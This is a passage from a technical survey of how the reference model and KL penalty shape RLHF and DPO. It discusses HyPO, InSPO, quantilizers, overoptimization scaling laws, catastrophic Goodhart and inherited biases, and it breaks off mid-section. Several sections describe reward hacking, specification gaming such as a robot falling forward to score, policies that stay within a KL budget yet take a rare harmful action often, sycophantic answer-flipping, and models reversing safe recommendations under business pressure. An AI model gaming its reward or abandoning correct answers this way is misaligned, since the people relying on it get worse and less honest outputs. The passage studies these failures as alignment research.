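Under the log-odds formula, the effect of a reward error depends on how often the reference model already produces the overrated response. Suppose the reward model overrates a response by one point and β is 0.1. The error multiplies the odds of that response by about 22,000. Gibberish that the reference model produces once in a million times would rise to only about 2% of responses, while a flattering falsehood that it produces once in a hundred times would rise to 99.6%. The prior therefore protects well against faults that the reference model almost never shows, but it also holds back equally rare improvements to the same degree.

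This reply doesn't refute Xiao and colleagues, whose result concerns a perfect reward. But it means the right anchor strength depends on whether the reference model or the reward model is more trustworthy for a given kind of prompt. If that varies between kinds of prompts, no single β is right for all of them.

### How DPO measures progress

DPO has no separate penalty, but it has the same reference model built into its loss. Raheja and Pochhi set out the derivation, which runs the formula for π_opt backwards. Since *r*(*y*) = β · ln( π_opt(*y*) / π_ref(*y*) ) + β · ln Z, a reward gap between two responses to the same prompt depends only on the two models' probabilities, and Z cancels. Putting that gap into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss for one pair:

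loss = −ln σ( β · (Δ − Δ_ref) ).

Here Δ is the policy's margin, the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and Δ_ref is the same margin for the reference model. The loss falls as the relative margin, Δ − Δ_ref, grows, whether or not the policy ranks the pair correctly. The size of each update is proportional to σ(−β · (Δ − Δ_ref)), which shrinks as the relative margin grows.

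*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem premature satisfaction. In its example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy's margin has risen to −1. The policy still favours the rejected response by 2.7 to 1, but the weight on the pair has dropped to 0.12.

Standard DPO gives a training signal even to pairs that the reference model ranks badly. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so every pair begins with a relative margin of zero and a weight of 0.5. A pair's weight falls only as the policy improves on it. When the policy's ranking becomes correct, the weight is 1 / (1 + e^(β · deficit)), where the deficit is the size of the negative reference margin. For a deficit of 3 nats, the weight is 0.05 when β is 1 but 0.43 when β is 0.1, the larger of the two values that Yuan and colleagues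 tried for standard DPO. But long responses can have much larger deficits, and a deficit of 50 nats at β = 0.1 reduces the weight to 0.007.

A fading weight slows learning, but the training target can also be wrong. If 70% of annotators prefer one response, the loss for that pair is lowest when the policy's margin exceeds the reference model's by 0.85/β, or 8.5 nats at β = 0.1. If the reference model favors the other response by more than that, the policy still ranks the pair incorrectly at the optimum. This is the same log-odds formula, with annotators' choices in place of an explicit reward.

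### Two attempts to reduce the dependence

Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref in the DPO loss with the larger of Δ_ref and zero. HyPO behaves like DPO when the reference model ranks a pair correctly. When the reference model ranks the pair wrongly, HyPO treats the model as indifferent, which in their example raises the pair's weight at the start of training from 0.5 to 0.95.

This is still necessary with a better reference model. On a standard set of preference data, even the best of three reference models based on Llama-3-8B gave the rejected response a higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Length may again account for some of these cases, because the comparison uses the probability of the whole response, which puts a longer preferred response at a disadvantage.

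The cleanest test changed only the loss and kept the starting model, data and settings the same. The policy ranked 60.4% of test pairs correctly with HyPO, up from 55.9% with DPO, and HyPO's responses won 55.9% of direct comparisons. The paper's main result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, also reflects a stronger reference model and an extra margin that the policy has to clear. In tests on Llama-3 models, the full method scored 8.9 points above DPO on average, and removing both additions lowered its score by 4.2 points, so the change to the loss accounts for roughly half the gain. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when an annotator mislabels a pair that the reference model ranks correctly, HyPO trains harder on the mistake.

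Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, argue that the best policy shouldn't depend on the reference model at all. They prove that the targets of DPO and standard reinforcement learning from human feedback do depend on it, and propose a policy that is given a competing response before generating its own. For each competing response, this policy can choose the response that people are most likely to prefer to it. The reference model determines how often each competing response appears, but not which response is best against it, so the ideal policy is the same for every reference model.

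The training method keeps less of this independence than the theorem implies. Its loss still divides the policy's probabilities by the reference model's, and it retains β. The deployed model also answers without being given a competing response, while the theorem applies to a policy that is given one. Adding InSPO to DPO raised Mistral-7B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 16.3% to 23.9%, and Llama-3-8B's from 32.6% to 35.3%. These gains don't show independence, which would require training with different reference models and getting the same behaviour.

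Independence from the reference model is also not obviously desirable. When preference data are scarce or noisy, a sensible method should fall back on something, most naturally the reference model. Li and colleagues' objection is stronger when data are plentiful, because the reference model's influence doesn't fade even then.

### Park's behavioural feasible set

The same arithmetic may matter to organizations that use a model they didn't train. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) considers businesses that ask commercial models for recommendations and can change the prompt but not the parameters. He defines the feasible set as the distributions over recommendations within some KL divergence κ of the model's answers to a neutral prompt. Developers set κ through training, and in his account prompting can move the model within the set but can't enlarge it.

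Suppose a model recommends option B with probability *p* under a neutral prompt. To make A at least as likely, the divergence has to reach

KL(½ ‖ *p*) = −½ · ln( 4*p*(1 − *p*) ).

The table compares this with the reward gap that would overturn the same preference in training.

| Baseline probability of B | Odds | KL budget needed to reverse (nats) | Reward gap needed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
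| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 0.51 | 2.20β |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 1.61 | 4.60β |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 2.76 | 6.91β |

These are minimum budgets for complete responses too, since sorting responses into two categories can only reduce the divergence between two models.

Park tested four models on 20 business dilemmas. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and two smaller commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In one dilemma, contamination in a food product is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing and monitor the contamination (A) or halt production and find the source (B). In every dilemma, B was the option closer to developers' published principles. Each model answered 50 times under a neutral prompt and 50 times under each of three added pressures: shareholders demanding profit, a looming bankruptcy, and competitors who had already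 chosen A. A reversal means the model mostly chose B under the neutral prompt and mostly chose A under pressure.

| | Llama base | Llama instruct | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas where the model favoured B at baseline | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Average probability of B in those dilemmas | 0.58 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average probability of B under pressure | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
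| Reversals | 20 of 30 | 5 of 57 | 15 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty, but GPT reversed in 78% of cases about the welfare of third parties, and Claude in 11%. The instruction-tuned Llama reversed less often as the required budget grew. It reversed at least once on two of the four dilemmas with the lowest requirements and on none of the nine with the highest.

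Going by the averages, pressure moved the base Llama model by 0.045 nats and the instruction-tuned one by 0.052, so the two were about equally responsive. The instruction-tuned model reversed its recommendation less often because it started much farther from an even split. The base model started so close to an even split that a change of two answers in 50 could count as a reversal. These results support a narrower conclusion than Park's claim that alignment training makes a model much less able to change its recommendation.

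A second study asked the two Llama models to rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions, with 50 rankings per decision. The base model put shareholders first in 69% of rankings and customers first in 8%. The instruction-tuned model put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%, but its priorities were hardly more equal. Park's measure of inequality, which adds up how far each group's share of the ranking points is from an equal share, fell from 0.316 to 0.300.

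He takes this to mean that equal treatment is far from the models' defaults. But his own formula gives a minimum budget of half the square of the inequality, or about 0.05 nats, which is a tenth of the budget needed to reverse a 90% recommendation. This is only a lower bound, and the study tried no prompts that asked for balance, so it doesn't show how hard balance would be to achieve.

Treating prompting as movement within a fixed KL budget has more basic problems. Claude chose to give long-term contractors employee benefits in all 50 neutral trials and in none of the 50 trials that mentioned bankruptcy. GPT's answers to a question about data collection changed just as completely when the prompt mentioned competitors, but didn't change under the other two pressures. A KL budget large enough to allow these changes would rule out very little. The tests used only three one-line additions and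 single-letter answers, so they can't establish what a more detailed prompt would do. The safer choice was always B, the second option, so the design can't separate a preference for safety from a preference for the letter or the position.

The training penalty doesn't impose such a budget in any case, because it compares the policy with the reference model on the same prompt and doesn't directly limit how much either model's answers change from one prompt to another. Park acknowledges that his neutral baseline may differ from the developer's reference model. The contractor dilemma shows how much this can matter. Mentioning bankruptcy cut the instruction-tuned Llama's probability of choosing B from 0.74 to 0.26, a divergence of 0.50 nats from its neutral answers. Its answers diverged by only 0.04 nats from those of the base model, which chose B with probability 0.40 on the same prompt.

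## How flaws of the starting model survive training

A flaw in the reference model can survive training for several reasons. The reward gap may be too small to overturn the model's preference at the chosen β. The policy may never produce the better behaviour, so training cannot reward it. Or the preference data may not include comparisons between the flawed behaviour and a better one. The finished model can look the same in all three cases, but each needs a different repair.

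### Three routes and how to tell them apart

A flaw can survive reinforcement learning if the model produces the better behaviour too rarely for training to reward it. Suppose a model admits ignorance in only one of every 10,000 responses to questions it can't answer. If training samples 64 responses per question, about 0.6% of these groups of 64 will contain an admission. In the other groups, a reward for admitting ignorance has no direct effect, however large it is.

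Guessing can also survive training when admissions of ignorance appear in the samples and earn a higher reward, because the KL anchor penalizes the policy for making them common. For example, the policy in the last section still guessed 93% of the time at β = 0.5.

The flaw can also persist because the preference data don't cover it. If annotators only compared answers to questions the model could answer, the reward model might score guesses and admissions of ignorance equally. The best policy would then have the same log-odds of guessing versus admitting ignorance as the reference model for any β above zero, so lowering β wouldn't help.

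Developers can distinguish the routes by changing one thing at a time. The table gives the expected results for reinforcement learning with a KL anchor when only one route is active.

| Change | Good behaviour too rare | Anchor too strong | Data never test for the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add examples of the good behaviour before reinforcement learning, but keep the old reference model | Flaw shrinks | Flaw tends to return | Flaw tends to return |
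| Lower β | Little change | Flaw shrinks | Little change |
| Add comparisons that cover the flaw | Little change | Little change | Flaw shrinks |

A flaw can also survive by several routes at once, and then changing any one thing may not help much. Training on a fixed set of response pairs, as DPO usually does, is a little different because the data can include good responses that the policy would never have produced.

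### The low-recall trap

Developers often make a small model by distillation, which here means training it on text that a larger model generates, and then align the small model because this is cheaper. Cha and Cho (2025) argue for the opposite order in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*. Their earlier paper, *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, found that a student concentrates on likely text and covers less of the rest as its teacher becomes more selective. They call this coverage *recall*. They argue that if distillation has removed a desirable behaviour, alignment falls into a low-recall trap.

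In the sampling trap, the first route above, a strong anchor keeps the policy close to the reference model early in training, so the policy rarely produces the missing behaviour. The learning trap is the second route. In reinforcement learning, the penalty on a response is β · ln(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)), which grows without limit as the reference probability approaches zero. In DPO, a very negative reference margin shrinks the updates.

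Both versions of the learning trap take effect later than this description suggests. The penalty starts at zero, so the anchor limits how far the policy can move but doesn't block its first steps. If a behaviour starts at a probability of one in a million, raising it to one in ten thousand incurs a penalty of 4.6β on each such response, and raising it to one in two incurs 13.1β. The last section showed a similar delay for DPO. Early in training, the sampling trap is the more serious obstacle.

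Cha and Cho first tested the idea on points in a plane. The true distribution had eight equal clusters in a three-by-three grid with the centre missing, and the goal was to make a model produce points from one chosen cluster. They fitted a model with six components to samples from this distribution. One pipeline distilled it into a model with four or three components and then aligned the smaller model, while the other aligned the six-component model before distilling it to the same size. The reward was 10 at the centre of the chosen cluster and fell quickly with distance.

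In their illustration, overall precision, the average log probability of the model's samples under the true distribution, hardly changed after distillation (from −2.272 to −2.270). Recall, the average log probability that the model gives to true samples, fell from −2.01 to −2.96. Target precision, which scores the model's samples against the chosen cluster alone, fell from −34.8 to −51.5. These are starting values, and the illustration used much sharper distillation (a setting of 10) than the appendix gives for the main experiments (1.25).

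After alignment, the align-first pipeline had higher reward and target precision than the distill-first pipeline across the anchor strengths and training lengths tested, with 20 runs at each setting. This held for GRPO, DPO and PPO, the reinforcement learning method used to train InstructGPT. Cha and Cho plot these final scores without printing their values, so it is clearer which pipeline did better than by how much. The distill-first pipeline's reward soon levelled off, and longer training didn't close the gap. Its results also varied more between runs, except when DPO used a fixed set of pairs.

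The distances between clusters help to distinguish the two traps. Neighbouring clusters are 1.5 units apart and have a variance of 0.05. If the reference model's nearest component is centred on a neighbouring cluster and has the same width, the target's centre is less probable than that component's centre by 1.5² / (2 × 0.05) = 22.5 nats. The reward can add about 10/β nats, which is too little when β is 1 but enough when β is below about 0.44. The distill-first pipeline often stalled even at β of 0.5 and below, which suggests that the anchor was not the only obstacle. A point at the neighbouring cluster's centre earns a reward of only 0.11, so most samples would have provided little information about where the target was. This calculation is rough, because a component fitted to more than one cluster would be wider.

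With β at 1 or above, the distill-first pipeline sometimes had the higher recall but very poor target precision. Cha and Cho call this misleading recall and attribute it to the model spreading probability indiscriminately. A simpler explanation is that a β this high anchored the model near its starting point, so it still covered the same clusters as before.

### Does size or lost coverage explain the gap?

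The language-model experiment used SmolLM2, a family of small open models. Cha and Cho treated the 1.7-billion-parameter version as the true distribution and generated 10 million texts from it, all beginning with the word "The". They trained a 360-million-parameter model on these texts, then distilled it into a 135-million-parameter model using slightly sharpened samples (temperature 0.95, where 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged). A second 135-million-parameter model, distilled at a temperature of 0.8, supplied the reward, which was higher for texts that this model assigned a higher probability.

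With PPO, aligning before distilling produced a final model with higher reward, target precision and recall, averaged over three runs. With DPO, reward and target precision were higher, but recall was slightly lower. Cha and Cho again give the final results only as plots. In the PPO experiment, the aligned 360-million-parameter model beat the distill-first model even before it was distilled, so the final distillation step can't account for the whole advantage.

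Model size remains a serious alternative explanation. The final models are equally large, but one pipeline aligned a model with 2.7 times as many parameters as the model aligned in the other. A larger model may learn the reward better. The plane experiment has the same problem, since the model with broader coverage also had more components. Cha and Cho regard size and coverage as linked, because a smaller network can represent fewer distinct behaviours, but a developer choosing a reference model would want to know which one matters. The experiment could have held size fixed by aligning two 135-million-parameter models, one trained on sharpened samples and one on unsharpened samples.

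Low-temperature distillation favors text to which the teacher assigns high probability, so the reward in this experiment favored common text. The low-recall trap, however, concerns desirable behavior that distillation has made rare. The result therefore supports aligning the larger model first when the budget allows, but it is weak evidence that this order works better because it avoids losing coverage. Cha and Cho acknowledge that they used small models, a noise-free reward and a single prompt.

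### Gender bias before and after DPO

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) looks more directly at a social harm, bias against transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people, in 16 Llama and Pythia models from an earlier generation. Each family was tested in two sizes, and each size in four versions: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a DPO-trained version of each of those two. In each DPO run, the starting model also served as the reference model, and β was 0.1. The preference data were meant to make the models helpful and harmless.

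In Ovalle and colleagues' main test, TANGO, a model continues sentences that disclose someone's gender identity, such as "Alex is genderfluid". They used 90,000 prompts with five continuations each, and a classifier marked whether each continuation showed negative regard for the person. The table gives the rate of negative continuations for gender-diverse identities minus the rate for binary ones, in percentage points.

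| | Base | Fine-tuned | DPO from base | DPO from fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

In all four cases, DPO left a gap 3.6 to 7.5 points larger when it started from the fine-tuned model than when it started from the base model. Ovalle and colleagues report that DPO from the base model reduced the gap in three of the four cases, but the reduction for Llama 7B is well within the margin of error. In the fourth case, Llama 13B, the gap more than doubled.

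The anchor can't be the whole explanation, because DPO made the gap in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B about three points wider than in the fine-tuned reference. Something in the preference data, or in how the models generalized from it, contributed to the increase. A search for five relevant terms found 1,043 examples in one of the three preference datasets, 250 in another and 12 in the third. Some came from Reddit arguments about transgender athletes, and others contained insults meant to elicit a refusal. Such examples hardly test whether a model continues an ordinary disclosure respectfully, which fits the third route. Ovalle and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of the data and the existing bias.

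When neutral continuations from the base model became much more negative after DPO, the most common new themes were social rejection, hardship and sexual content. Before DPO, for example, Llama 13B described a bigender person's transition as slow but important. Afterward, it described the same person as "living a lie" and afraid of being fired.

A second test used WinoQueer, a set of stigmatizing statements collected from the community they target. Ovalle and colleagues took 15,600 pairs of statements, one about a gender-diverse group and one about a binary group, and measured how much DPO had raised each statement's log probability relative to the reference model. The statement about the gender-diverse group had the larger increase in 83% of pairs for Llama 7B trained from the base model and 78% when trained from the fine-tuned one. For Llama 13B, the figures were 74% from the base model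 and 92% from the fine-tuned one. Only Pythia 2.8B trained from its fine-tuned version came close to an even split.

Ovalle and colleagues tried to trace these results back to the reference model by correlating its lean with the statement DPO favored. The correlations for Llama were positive but weak, at most 0.21, and those for Pythia ranged from about zero to −0.37. They interpreted a positive correlation as a sign that DPO had preserved a bias. But a policy that copied the reference model exactly would show no increase for any statement, and therefore no correlation, so a correlation near zero is compatible with perfect preservation. A positive correlation is better evidence that DPO strengthened existing leanings than that it preserved them.

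Model developers would probably have missed harms to gender-diverse people. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed the bias tests reported for 15 leading preference-tuned models and found that the tests consistently covered binary gender but included little about gender-diverse people.

### Changing the base model or the fine-tuning

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) found that two base models with clearly different patterns of covert racial bias each largely kept their own pattern after training. They measured this bias by giving a model text in African American English or Standard American English and checking which personality traits and occupations it then assigned high probability. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO, ORPO and an online reinforcement learning method, and repeated the DPO experiment on Mistral 7B.

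ORPO, which has no reference model, altered Llama's associations somewhat more than other methods did, but the same general pattern remained, so the bias can survive without a KL anchor. The pattern also persisted when Barnhart and colleagues translated the preference data into African American English. The translation exposed the model to the dialect but added no comparisons between stereotyped and unstereotyped judgements of its speakers, so the data still didn't test for the flaw.

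They conclude that fine-tuning on example answers before DPO "calcifies" biases. On texts matched for meaning, DPO changed Llama's trait associations by an average of 0.175 without prior fine-tuning and 0.053 with it. But these averages combine favourable and unfavourable traits, so a smaller change is not necessarily a smaller improvement.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared how pretraining and fine-tuning data affect a model's cognitive biases. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a clustering score that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretrained model scored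 0.10, grouping by instruction data 0.03 and random grouping 0.01. Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same order, but even grouping by pretrained model produced only loose clusters.

Some of these biases were barely visible before fine-tuning. OLMo's tendency to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions rose from 0.00 to 0.53 in its original fine-tuned version. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out.

 

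*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) follows OLMo-2 through its released training stages and measures how often a misleading cue, such as a user's stated opinion, makes the model abandon an answer it knew. The base model did so in 5.3% of cases and the fine-tuned model in 57.7%. An internal signal predicted when the model would give in almost as accurately after fine-tuning (0.755, where 0.5 is chance) as in the final model (0.759). Preference training started from the fine-tuned model, which already had the flaw, and returning to the base model's answers would have removed most of the problem.

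None of these studies isolates the effect of the reference model. Cha and Cho, Ovalle and colleagues, and Barnhart and colleagues all vary the reference model, but they also change the starting weights. Itzhak and colleagues vary the pretrained model without any preference training. The OLMo-2 study follows a single line of models, so it can show when a flaw appeared but not what effect a different reference model would have had. Isolating that effect would require several runs with the same starting weights, data and reward, each with a different reference model in the penalty.

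### Is a web-trained model a principled starting point?

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) raised the general objection before most of these experiments. It calls a model pretrained on web text "a convenient initialization – not a principled one". Such a model inherits harmful biases from the text, and these can persist through later training.

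A flaw in the starting model can survive through the reward as well as the anchor. If the base model's confident answers tend to be correct, a reward model may learn to reward a confident tone, and training will then reinforce confidence even where the answer is wrong. Lowering β, which weakens the anchor, would make this worse.

Enough later training might outweigh a bad start. Casper and colleagues partly accept this, since they class the problem as tractable, meaning that better methods could address it without abandoning human feedback. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether later training outweighs the starting point in reward models, which developers also usually build from pretrained language models. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical preference data and settings, then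 used them to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships.

More data narrowed the difference, and about 100,000 preference pairs were enough to offset it. That supports the reply, but two other comparisons count against it. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. A Llama and a Gemma reward model from another team remained far apart after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method deliberately preserved parts of the original language model, though, which may explain why.

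The starting model can therefore influence the result through both the anchor and the reward. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect, in which reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for their training data. Standard tests may miss such leanings because, as *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes, reward-model benchmarks cover bias, fairness and moral judgement only sparsely.

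Closing the gap between two reward models also achieves less than correcting a flaw. Valuing freedom or love more highly is not an error, and two models that come to agree may still share a fault that neither the preference data nor comparing the models would reveal.

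## What staying close to a trusted model does and does not guarantee

If the starting model has serious flaws, an anchor can preserve them. One reason developers use anchors is that they expect a policy that stays close to an acceptable model to remain acceptable, even if the reward is partly wrong.

The argument assumes that the reference model behaves acceptably and that the distance measure tracks harm, meaning a policy can't become much more harmful without moving far away. If both assumptions are true, a small distance means little added harm. Inherited flaws count against the first assumption. The second can fail even when the reference model behaves well, depending on how developers measure the distance and from what.

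### Quantilizers

The argument is clearest for the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by measured reward and draws at random from the best fraction *q* of the distribution. When *q* is 1, it imitates the base, and as *q* shrinks, it approaches ordinary maximization.

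Keeping only the top fraction *q* makes each surviving action at most 1/*q* times as probable as before. So for any cost *c* that is never negative,

Σ Q(*a*) · *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ D(*a*) · *c*(*a*),

where D is the base distribution and Q is the quantilizer's. Nobody has to know what the cost is for this to hold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the case of *q* = 0.01, where the expected cost is at most 100 times that of the base. If the base causes an accident in one decision out of a million, the quantilizer causes one in at most one decision out of 10,000. But if the base causes an accident in one decision out of 50, the bound exceeds 100% and rules out nothing.

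The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. If an agent makes three separate choices with *q* = 0.01, a harmful sequence of three can become a million (100³) times as probable. A quantilizer for a language model would therefore have to rank whole responses rather than single tokens. Taylor also pointed out that in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results, a quantilizer could multiply the base's risks without keeping the benefits that made them worth taking.

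Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows when a quantilizer's guarantee is the best available. Suppose true performance is the measured reward plus a hidden part, and the hidden part lowers the human demonstrators' true performance by at most *k* on average. If the hidden part can only do harm, a quantilizer loses at most *k*/*q* to it, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. The online essay *when to use quantilization* considers the second case the right one for fully autonomous agents, because their actions can have far-reaching effects, both good and bad. It leaves open whether the first case fits any important narrower task.

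Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, with human play as the base. Agents that maximized the measured reward exploited it in all three, for example by leaning a hopping robot forward until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than these agents, but only one, with *q* = 0.01 on the hopping robot, clearly beat plain imitation. Imitation did somewhat better on the other two tasks, even in pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Scarce data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations contained only about four.

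### What a KL budget allows

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base. But another policy within 4.6 nats of the base can be much less safe, because KL divergence limits only an average, whereas the quantilizer limits how much more probable *every* action can become.

Suppose the base takes some harmful action once in a million decisions. The quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000. Another policy could take it 38% of the time and otherwise behave like the base, and its divergence would be

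0.38 · ln(0.38 / 0.000001) + 0.62 · ln(0.62) ≈ 4.9 − 0.3 = 4.6 nats.

Whether training produces such a policy depends on the reward. For rewards between −B and B, Kang's result gives a guarantee similar to a quantilizer's. The best policy under a KL penalty with weight β makes no response more than e^(2B/β) times as probable as it is under the trusted model. With B = 1, that factor is about 100 when β is 0.43, but 485 million when β is 0.1, which is no practical protection. If the reward has no upper limit, the theorem gives no such factor.

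### Overoptimization curves

The standard measurements of what happens as a policy moves away come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement and used its choices on 100,000 pairs of responses to train and check smaller proxy models. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked both scores. When they picked the best of *n* samples, the gold score rose and then fell, following the √KL formula for reward hacking given earlier. For reinforcement learning, they fitted

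gold score = *d* · (*a* − *b* · ln *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-*n* sampling for a similar improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. They noted that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially with only a small increase in KL, as in the 38% example.

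Methods without a separate reward model follow a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the budget should depend on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain over the base policy is at most

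σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2*p*M) ) ),

where *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more distance can't raise this ceiling, but it does give the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons therefore justifies only about 4.6 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gain depends on M, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For their smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that gain, but log M explained 99.0%, so the result supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

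All these curves show average quality, which can rise while a rare and serious harm becomes more common.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that average measured reward can be unreliable even when a policy stays very close to the trusted model. They treat measured reward as true utility plus an error. A quantity, such as this error, is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, so enormous values are rare but not extremely rare. They prove that if measured reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target and any KL budget above zero, however small, some policy within that budget has an average measured reward above the target.

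The table illustrates this with two invented distributions. In the heavy-tailed one, the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³, and in the light-tailed one with probability e^(−*x*). Each policy makes extreme errors more common and otherwise behaves like the base.

| Policy | Heavy tail: reward gain | Heavy tail: KL (nats) | Light tail: reward gain | Light tail: KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
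| Error above 1,000 in 1% of responses | 15 | 0.15 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Error above 1,000,000 in 0.01% of responses | 150 | 0.003 | 100 | 100 |

With the heavy tail, the second policy has ten times the gain of the first and about a fiftieth of the divergence. If the extreme responses are no more useful than ordinary ones, true utility doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. With the light tail, each point of reward requires about one nat of divergence, so a tight limit on divergence allows only a small gain.

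Light-tailed error alone doesn't guarantee that optimization helps. Kwa and colleagues prove that true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit. Independence is a strong condition. Suppose the reward model is accurate for very good and very bad responses but noisy for mediocre ones. Its errors could average zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for the highest rewards would mostly pick mediocre responses that the model overrated. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall.

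To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the Llama model and would gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

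These results are reassuring for two fairly small models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. The theorem shows that a bad policy exists near the base, but not that training will find it. Capping the reward rules out the problem but can introduce a new error. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one. Another remedy is to change the distance measure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a reward guarantee for Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can penalize large increases in probability more heavily than KL does.

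### Closeness to an imitation

Developers rarely know how likely an agent they trust, such as a careful person, would be to take each action. Instead, they have a model that learned to imitate people. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to such a model without staying close to the person it imitates.

The reason is the order of the distributions in the KL formula. Training an imitator on examples puts the trusted agent first, which heavily penalizes the imitator for missing something the agent does but barely penalizes it for adding something the agent never does. If a person never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it one time in a thousand, the person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A policy that takes the action 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.37 nats from the imitator but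 an infinite divergence from the person.

Cohen and colleagues argue that giving the imitator more data helps very little in new situations. They study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts reward-maximizing behaviour. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, so the second keeps its weight relative to the first. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the first's weight. A policy can then adopt the switched behaviour with a KL divergence from the imitator of only roughly 14 nats, even if the person would never act that way. Simple unprecedented events become scarcer as data accumulate, but extremely slowly.

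No real language model reasons like this, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token episode.

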